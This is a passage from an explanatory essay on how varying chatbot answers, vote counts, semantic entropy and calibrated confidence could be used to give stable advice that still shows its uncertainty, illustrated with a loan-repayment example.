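Participants in Lee and colleagues' study read the passages and then answered three questions about them. Conflicting passages raised their scores by 0.13 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.20). The gain was 0.11 with two passages, and there was no significant effect with three. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

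However, people who read consistent passages scored about the same on average as people who read inconsistent ones. The benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right and whether a wrong one came first. Lee and colleagues call the score "comprehension", but one of the three questions asked for the main answer, and people scored higher when more of their passages were right. The score therefore seems to measure both how carefully people read and whether they had the right answer.

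Kim and colleagues asked questions with only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer from Theta was right. Their result therefore implies that participants were more accurate when Theta's explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes another experiment with Theta, in which the consistency of its explanations affected all the secondary measures of reliance but had no reliable effect on accuracy. Participants were right 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong.

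*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of the model's uncertainty on hard medical questions. Participants without a display got 65.7% right, and those who saw one uncertainty estimate for the whole answer got 61.7%. Scores with two more detailed displays fell in between, and none of the differences was significant. The paper suggests that the model's estimates may have been overconfident. Even a participant who reported carefully checking the information online and being very confident got only half of the answers right.

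One of Swoopes and colleagues' questions shows how a count could mislead. The puzzle asked which of three women has an elder brother, and the right answer was Clarissa. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, although the puzzle states that she is the oldest in her family. A notice based on those openings would have read "8 of 10 answers say Keira" and left out the evidence that this was wrong. Someone who read the full answers could have noticed that one of the eight ended by naming Clarissa, and that several others stated that Keira's brother must be younger.

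### Facts and matters of judgment

When two answers to a factual question conflict, at least one must be wrong, and the user can often look up which. But if a user asks for advice about a loan and gets conflicting answers, the decision may be close, and she can't look up how much she should value security over lower interest payments. Knowing that the answers differ may itself be useful, since she might then give more weight to her own preference or discuss the decision with her partner.

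The evidence on advice comes from four of Swoopes and colleagues' participants, who read answers to a senior engineer who wanted the one most effective way to keep a healthy work-life balance. The researchers found that people minded disagreement less here than on factual questions, and suggest that several answers may be better than one. But most of the answers recommended setting boundaries, and much of the other advice was compatible with that. "Take exercise" and "keep fixed working hours" don't conflict in the way that "repay the loan" and "keep the savings" do.

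One of the four said that seeing more answers increased their trust because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". Seeing several opinions can broaden a person's view, but it also makes it easier to pick the one they already wanted. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants did something similar with a question of fact, choosing the passage that fitted what they already believed. A user who hoped to keep her savings could treat three dissenting answers out of ten as permission to do so.

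None of these experiments gave people directly opposed advice on a personal decision and then recorded what they did. Warren and colleagues' questions about a plant and a medicine were requests for advice in everyday terms, but the researchers could mark every reply right or wrong.

For the loan, a more useful notice might explain why the answers differ: "Most answers recommend repaying because of the interest. Some recommend keeping the savings in case you lose your job." The user knows how secure her job is, so she can weigh that risk herself. To write such a notice, the software would have to summarize the reasons in all ten answers, and that summary could also vary from run to run.

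### Cost, reading time and repeated warnings

A disagreement notice needs the same extra samples as a vote, so a service that already takes votes could report the vote count with almost no added computation. Other services could show the first answer immediately and add the notice when the remaining samples finish, but by then the user may have stopped reading.

Showing all the answers takes more of the user's time. Lee and colleagues' passages were up to 180 words long, and ten of that length would take more than seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Swoopes and colleagues used much shorter answers and allowed up to four minutes for ten. Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload than with one answer, but the researchers suspect that some may not have read the answers closely enough to notice the extra work. The colored highlighting made no significant difference either.

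Even three passages may be too many. Lee and colleagues think the extra reading led people to skim, and that most participants followed the majority instead of comparing the arguments. They recommend showing one answer if the model is right more than 90% of the time on that kind of question, and two otherwise. They base this partly on simulations of more and less accurate models, which reused the responses of the same 252 people to a single question. They also propose showing the two most common answers with the share of samples that support each, but they didn't test this.

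People may also stop paying attention to notices that appear too often. Lee and colleagues and Warren and colleagues showed each person only one case, so we can't tell from their experiments how quickly this happens. In the survey, only 14 of the 1,000 chatbot users said they always verified replies, so a service can't expect users to check carefully after every notice.

How often a warning appears depends on the rule that triggers it. Suppose the service samples ten answers and warns the user if even one differs from the majority. On a question where 95% of the model's answers agree, the user would see a warning 40% of the time. If the rule requires at least three differing answers, that falls to about 1%.

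### The count is also an estimate

A count from ten samples is an uncertain guide to how the model usually answers. If a share *p̂* of *n* answers gives a recommendation, a standard 95% interval for its true share among the model's answers, called the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96. For seven answers out of ten, it runs from 40% to 89%. A more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 35% to 93%. The model may therefore recommend repaying the loan nearly nine times out of ten, or it may recommend keeping the savings more often than not. The interval narrows slowly as the service takes more samples.

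| Answers that recommend repaying | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

These intervals cover only the luck of the draw, not changes to the question's wording or to the model.

The reported count also changes when someone asks again. If the true share of answers that recommend repaying is 70%, ten new answers will contain seven such recommendations only 27% of the time. They will contain five or fewer 15% of the time, and nine or ten another 15%. If both members of a couple ask about the loan, they will see the same count only about one time in five. One might read "9 of 10 answers advise repaying" and the other "5 of 10", even though the model and the question are the same.

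Showing a notice only above some level of disagreement doesn't remove this variation. If the notice appears when at least three of ten answers dissent, a user who asks about the loan has a 62% chance of seeing it, and the two partners would both see it or both not see it only 53% of the time. If the service took 50 samples and showed a notice when at least ten dissented, the notice would appear 96% of the time on the loan question and almost never on the question where 95% of answers agree. This would be much more consistent but cost five times as much.

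Even ten matching answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the Wilson interval for ten out of ten has a lower bound of 72%. The participant who would have stopped checking Google after ten matches could have been using a model that gives a different answer a quarter of the time.

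## Can advice be stable and still show how uncertain it is?

Training a model on its own majority answers can make close questions look as settled as clear ones. Storing one answer or fixing the random seed has a stronger effect, because a close question and a clear one may then both get "repay" every time, and a user can't tell them apart by asking again.

### Variation as evidence

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic output in general, writing that it "kills the ability to model uncertainty". A language model computes probabilities over many possible answers, so an engineer who allows only one answer per question hides most of what the model has computed. They also report that developers who test one answer per prompt underestimate the danger of rare outputs. If a harmful answer has a 1% chance of appearing, 100 samples will reveal it 63%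 of the time, while greedy decoding may never show it.

On this view, a mechanism that makes advice repeat can be worse than none, because it makes a random answer look like a firm belief. James Shull, a judge, tossed a coin in a custody case, and his decision wouldn't have been any better if he had written down the result and given it to everyone who asked.

Joshi and colleagues want limits on how answers vary. The proportions of different answers should stay the same from day to day, and small changes in the question shouldn't change what the answers mean. Steady proportions help a developer, who can sample many times and measure them, but the couple who each ask about their loan once still have a 42% chance of getting opposite advice.

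Advice can be stable and still show uncertainty, because a recommendation and a confidence level are separate outputs. A weather forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain and advise everyone to take an umbrella. A chatbot service could sample the model's answers in private, give every user with the same facts the same recommendation, and show a confidence level with it. The objection does hold against a service that gives a fixed recommendation and tells the user nothing else. Developers could still test thousands of samples for dangerous outputs before release.

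### From a probability to one recommendation

Doctors face this problem whenever they have to treat or not treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. As *Rational decision making in medicine* explains, evidence comes in degrees but the decision doesn't, and a threshold connects them. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer. If the patient has the disease with probability *p*, the expected values of treating and not treating are

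$$EU(\text{treat}) = pU_1 + (1-p)U_2, \qquad EU(\text{don't treat}) = pU_3 + (1-p)U_4$$

*U*₁ and *U*₂ are the values of treating a sick patient and a healthy one, and *U*₃ and *U*₄ are the values of leaving them untreated. The benefit of treating a sick patient is *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃, and the harm of treating a healthy one is *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂. Treating has the higher expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

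$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

*How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. If an antibiotic would do four times as much good in an infected patient as harm in an uninfected one, the doctor should prescribe it when the probability of infection is above 20%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

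The same rule works for the loan. Suppose repaying early saves a woman $600 if she gets through the year without needing her savings, but leaves her $1,400 worse off if she loses her job and has to borrow at a higher rate. She should repay early if the chance that she won't need the savings is above 1,400/(1,400 + 600), or 70%.

| Chance that she won't need the savings | Expected gain from repaying | Recommendation |
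|---|---|---|
| 90% | $400 | Repay |
| 72% | $40 | Repay |
| 68% | −$40 | Keep the savings |
| 50% | −$400 | Keep the savings |

The rule gives the same recommendation whenever the beliefs and stakes are the same, however uncertain those beliefs are. A friend with the same job prospects might get different advice because her parents would lend her money in an emergency. If their help reduces her possible loss to $400, her threshold falls to 40%.

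A small change in an estimate near the threshold can still reverse the recommendation. The expected gain is (*p* − 0.70) × $2,000, so an estimate that moves from 72% to 68% changes the advice from "repay" to "keep the savings". At either estimate, the two options differ by only $40 in expected value, so this reversal matters little. A random draw can also move the estimate between 90% and 50%, and that reversal would matter much more.

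### The cost of drawing the advice at random

Joshi and colleagues are right that a single answer conveys less than a distribution. It doesn't follow that users should each get a random draw from that distribution. Suppose a service believes with 70% probability that option A is better than option B, and its beliefs are calibrated, meaning that in 70% of such cases A really is better. If it always recommends A, it is right 70% of the time. If it recommends A to 70% of users and B to 30%, it is right with probability

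$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Psychologists call this second strategy probability matching.

| Belief in the better-supported option | Right if the service commits | Right if it samples |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

With two options, sampling lowers the chance of being right by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is never more than 12.5 percentage points. With any number of options, sampling is right with probability Σ*p*ₖ², which is at most the largest *p*ₖ, so it can't do better than committing to the most probable option. When the stakes differ, as with the loan, the service should commit to the option with the highest expected value, because the expected value of choosing at random is an average over the options and can't exceed the highest.

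This argument requires a belief about the world, such as a 70% chance that the user will keep her job, but the share of a model's answers that recommend repaying is a fact about the model. Following earlier work, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish stability from confidence, which is how certain a model is that one answer is correct. If the two always matched, a service could sample several answers and report the share that agree as the model's confidence.

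### Does the spread of answers measure uncertainty?

The best-known test of this idea uses semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that entailed each other. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of these groups, computed from each group's share of the answers. It is zero when the answers are unanimous. For 20 answers in two groups, using natural logarithms, a 19–1 split scores 0.20, a 14–6 split 0.61 and an even split 0.69. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. This can mislead when only two recommendations are possible, because the same 70–30 split scores 0.27 with ten answers and 0.20 with 20.

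Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They tested semantic entropy by measuring how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that counted every wording separately.

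The spread of answers therefore contains information about errors, at least for the open models from 2023 that made up most of those tested. But the software can still group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The software put them in different groups and flagged a confabulation.

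For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. A service could check an answer about a loan in the same way. The samples might differ on whether early repayment carries a penalty even if they all recommend repaying, and the user would want to know that before she acts.

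### Agreement on a wrong answer

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors. They took questions that a model got wrong with greedy decoding, sampled 15 more answers to each, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

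On errors that varied, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about as well as guessing or worse. These low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have practically no variation between samples, while some right answers vary. More worryingly, among models with one billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

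Common misconceptions are especially hard to catch this way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions. Methods that read the model's internal activations scored 0.77 to 0.92 on the same test, but customers of a commercial service can't see those activations.

A second model can expose some of the errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed a hard science question with four options, they chose the same wrong option 71% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 71% covers only questions that both models missed. Still,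 a second model's agreement isn't independent confirmation that an answer is right.

A model's samples can also agree on questions that divide people. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the tasks that people had done in 258 psychology experiments, many of which involved judgments with no right answer. When they ran a model repeatedly at a temperature of 1, its answers varied much less than people's. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%.

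In one task, participants saw three numbers produced by an unknown program, 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether it was likely to produce 41 as well. Only two of 11 people thought so, but three leading models each answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. The question would have seemed easy to anyone who judged its difficulty by whether a model's ten answers matched.

Disagreement among people is different from uncertainty about a fact, and a model could be right to be more decided than a crowd. But a user who wants to know whether reasonable people would disagree about her loan can't find out by sampling one model ten times. Asking the model to predict how people's answers would be distributed works better. When Wu and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on text tasks, its predictions were typically 0.11 away from the real distribution, compared with 0.29 for repeated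 samples, where zero is a perfect match.

### Is the size of the majority a confidence?

To measure calibration error, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence. If bin *b* holds *n*ᵦ of *N* answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* applies this to vote shares. The table shows its results on the science questions, with 50 samples per question for the GPT models and ten for Claude. The rows cover partly different sets of questions.

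| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 36% | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more consistently than its smaller version did, but it was no more accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 was also more consistent than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet had a lower calibration error (0.24) and slightly higher accuracy (63% against 58%). When one of these models gives the same answer 90% of the time, that doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

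Some of the agreement also came from the order of the answer options. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the smaller model's did on 35%. Both models picked option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A developer who asks a model to choose from a list of recommendations should therefore vary their order between samples, or the vote may partly measure a preference for certain positions.

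To be useful, a model's confidence scores must match its accuracy on average and also be higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question has zero calibration error, but nobody can tell from its scores which answers to doubt.

### Can the model simply say how sure it is?

A service could also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but the number varies with how the service asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.126 between the confidence that models stated in two formats, one of them a whole number from 0 to 100. The study's preset minimum for treating stated confidence as a stable property of the model was 0.60.

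Small models often state almost the same confidence every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Size seems to help, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that larger models' stated confidence is more robust to changes in how it is requested.

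A model's stated confidence may also change during a conversation for no good reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked stated confidence while a user repeated a question, agreed with the answer or contradicted it. In a small Qwen model, it shifted with the length of the conversation instead of with the evidence. The paper also tracked P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. P(True) separated right from wrong answers well and barely moved when the user asked again, though it did respond to contradiction. A service that can read token probabilities might therefore get a steadier signal from P(True) than from a stated percentage.

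Training can bring stated confidence closer to the truth. *Position* (2026) proposes scoring a model's confidence against how often its repeated answers to the same question are right, using a rule that rewards honesty. The squared error is one such rule. If the model is right with probability *p* and states *q*, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.27 for stating 95%, so training against this penalty discourages exaggeration.

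*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training made a model uncertain on questions where it had been confidently wrong, without making its reasoning less accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines training with a vote, taking the most common answer across samples and averaging the confidence stated in the samples that gave it. Training cut the calibration error of this average from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on tests similar to the training data, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on unfamiliar ones. People's requests for advice seldom resemble a benchmark, so the 18-point error is probably the better guide. An error that large could easily put a borderline case on the wrong side of a threshold.

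These methods need right answers to compare with, and a question like "Should I repay the loan?" doesn't have one. But a prediction behind the advice, such as whether the person will need her savings within a year, can be checked when the year is over. Confidence is therefore easier to check if the service attaches it to such a prediction instead of to the advice as a whole. That would also reduce a problem that Warren and colleagues found among users, who understood a bare confidence percentage in several conflicting ways.

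### The case for leaving some variation

Even if a good confidence statement can show uncertainty without varying the advice, variation may protect people from all sharing one adviser's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question, and the service assigns a calibrated 70% probability to one of two options being right. If it always recommends that option, there is a 30% chance that all 10,000 get the wrong advice. If it instead picks an option at random for each person, using the same 70/30 odds, about 3,000 get the wrong advice when the favored option is right and about 7,000 when it is wrong.

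Committing still misleads fewer people on average, 3,000 against 4,200. Which policy is better depends on how the harm adds up. If each mistake does the same harm no matter how many others make it, as with most household loans, the service should commit. If the harm grows with the square of the share of people misled, sampling does less damage on average (0.21 against 0.30, where 1 is the harm from misleading everyone). A bank run would be such a case, because each withdrawal makes the others more dangerous.

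Computer scientists call widespread reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each person it replaces. In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A shared algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 10% and last 30%. Both firms work down the same list, so one of them hires her if she is ranked first or second, which happens 70% of the time.

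Now suppose each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks the best candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The recruiter who chooses first hires her half the time. When he doesn't, the other recruiter, judging independently, still prefers her to the remaining rival 62.5% of the time. Each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm, but the second can correct the first's mistake, so the chance that one of them hires her is about 81%.

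Monoculture can also concentrate bad outcomes on the same people. If three lenders each independently reject 20% of the same 10,000 applicants, about 80 people will fail to get a loan anywhere. If all three use the same model, 2,000 people will, even though the lenders issue 6,000 rejections in both cases. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization and reports that sharing training data reliably made it worse on standard fairness tests. With foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, the effect depended on the method of adaptation.

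*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies use the same service to screen résumés. It also summarizes Creel and Hellman's argument that "systemic exclusion", in which the same system causes a person to be rejected everywhere, is unfair even if the system is accurate overall. Such exclusion is hardest to justify when the rule is arbitrary. An applicant rejected by one employer over a résumé's format can still apply to others, but if they all use a model with the same quirk, they could all reject the applicant.

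*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning monoculture by quick analogy with agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. The paper considers exclusion and two worries about agency, that people may have too little power to improve their prospects under a single system or too much power to game it. Advice also differs from lending, because a user who gets bad advice can ignore it or ask somebody else, while an applicant whom every lender rejects can't borrow.

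Asking a second adviser helps only if it is really different from the first. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions, pairs of models from different companies agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, while each agreed with the court about half the time. The models may share a bias, or the summaries they all read may have leaned toward one side.

Random token choice does little to fix monoculture, because it changes only the cases where the model is already uncertain. Suppose the three lenders sample from their shared model, and it rejects each of the 2,000 applicants 95% of the time. About 1,700 of them would still get no loan. Using different models, different data or a human reviewer would help more. Where society wants different people to get different outcomes, an open lottery among borderline cases is easier to defend than a temperature setting that nobody chose for that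 purpose.

A service can also vary its advice between users but keep it fixed for each one. If it assigns each household a random number and records it, 70% of households could get one recommendation and 30% the other, and each household would get the same advice whenever it asked. This would suit the rare questions where everyone doing the same thing is itself dangerous. For other questions, sampling would make the advice less accurate for no benefit.

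Another argument for variation is that people can average independent judgments. Ten friends who ask a sampling chatbot about the same investment can compare its answers and find the majority view, but they would learn nothing new from ten copies of a stored answer. However, most people ask alone and only once, and the service can draw the ten samples itself and combine them before anyone acts. Friends who want more independent opinions would learn more by asking different advisers.

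### One request from start to finish

The example of the woman with the loan shows how these parts could work together. Its figures are invented, and none of the studies above tested all the steps as one system.

A borrower asks in March whether to repay her loan early. The service first asks for relevant facts, including her savings, her job and the terms of the loan. It then calculates that repaying early would gain her $600 if she doesn't need the savings within a year and lose her $1,400 if she does. The threshold for recommending repayment is therefore a 70% chance that she won't need the savings in that time.

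It then asks the model 21 times, in the same words, for the chance that she will get through the year without the savings. These requests run outside her conversation, so her arguments for one answer can't influence them. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) gives a reason for this precaution: asking models to state their confidence with each answer made them easier to talk out of that answer in 12 of 18 combinations of model and test.

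Next, the service corrects each estimate using earlier cases with known outcomes. For example, if borrowers managed without their savings only 76% of the time when the model had estimated 80%, an estimate of 80% becomes 76%. Taking more samples couldn't replace this step, because all 21 might be too high for the same reason.

After the correction, 16 estimates are above 70% and five are below, so the vote is 16–5 for repaying. The median estimate is 76%. With an odd number of samples and none exactly at the 70% threshold, most estimates always fall on the same side of it as the median, so the recommendation can't contradict the stated confidence. By the Beta formula used earlier to decide when to stop sampling, "repay" has a 99% chance of being the model's majority view.

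The service tells her: "Repay the loan. There is about a 76% chance that you won't need your savings this year, and repaying is better if that chance is above 70%. This is fairly close, so keep the savings if you know of a risk to your job that you haven't mentioned." She doesn't see the 99%, which measures how reliably the vote found the model's majority view, not the chance that the advice will turn out well.

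The service stores the following record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | Loan terms, savings, job, date |
| Stakes | Gain of $600 or loss of $1,400 |
| Threshold | 70% |
| Estimate | Median 76%, from 21 samples |
| Vote | 16 for repaying, 5 for keeping the savings |
| Recommendation | Repay |
| Reasons to reopen | A changed fact, a discovered mistake, or a new estimate at least 5 points below the threshold |

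The next day, her partner asks the same question in different words. The service uses the facts in his question to find the record and gives him the same recommendation and 76% figure. If she asks "Are you sure?", the service explains the record rather than generating a new answer.

In April the provider replaces the model, and the new one gives a median of 68%. The recommendation stands because this is less than five points below the threshold. If the new estimate is right, keeping the old advice costs her $40 in expected value. Each point is worth $20, so the five-point margin limits this cost to $100. At 64%, the record would have gone to a human reviewer.

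In May, before she has repaid anything, her employer announces layoffs. Because a fact has changed, the margin no longer applies and the service repeats the whole procedure. The median falls to 55%, which makes repaying $300 worse than keeping the savings. The service now advises her to keep the savings, says the layoffs are the reason, and sends her partner the same correction.
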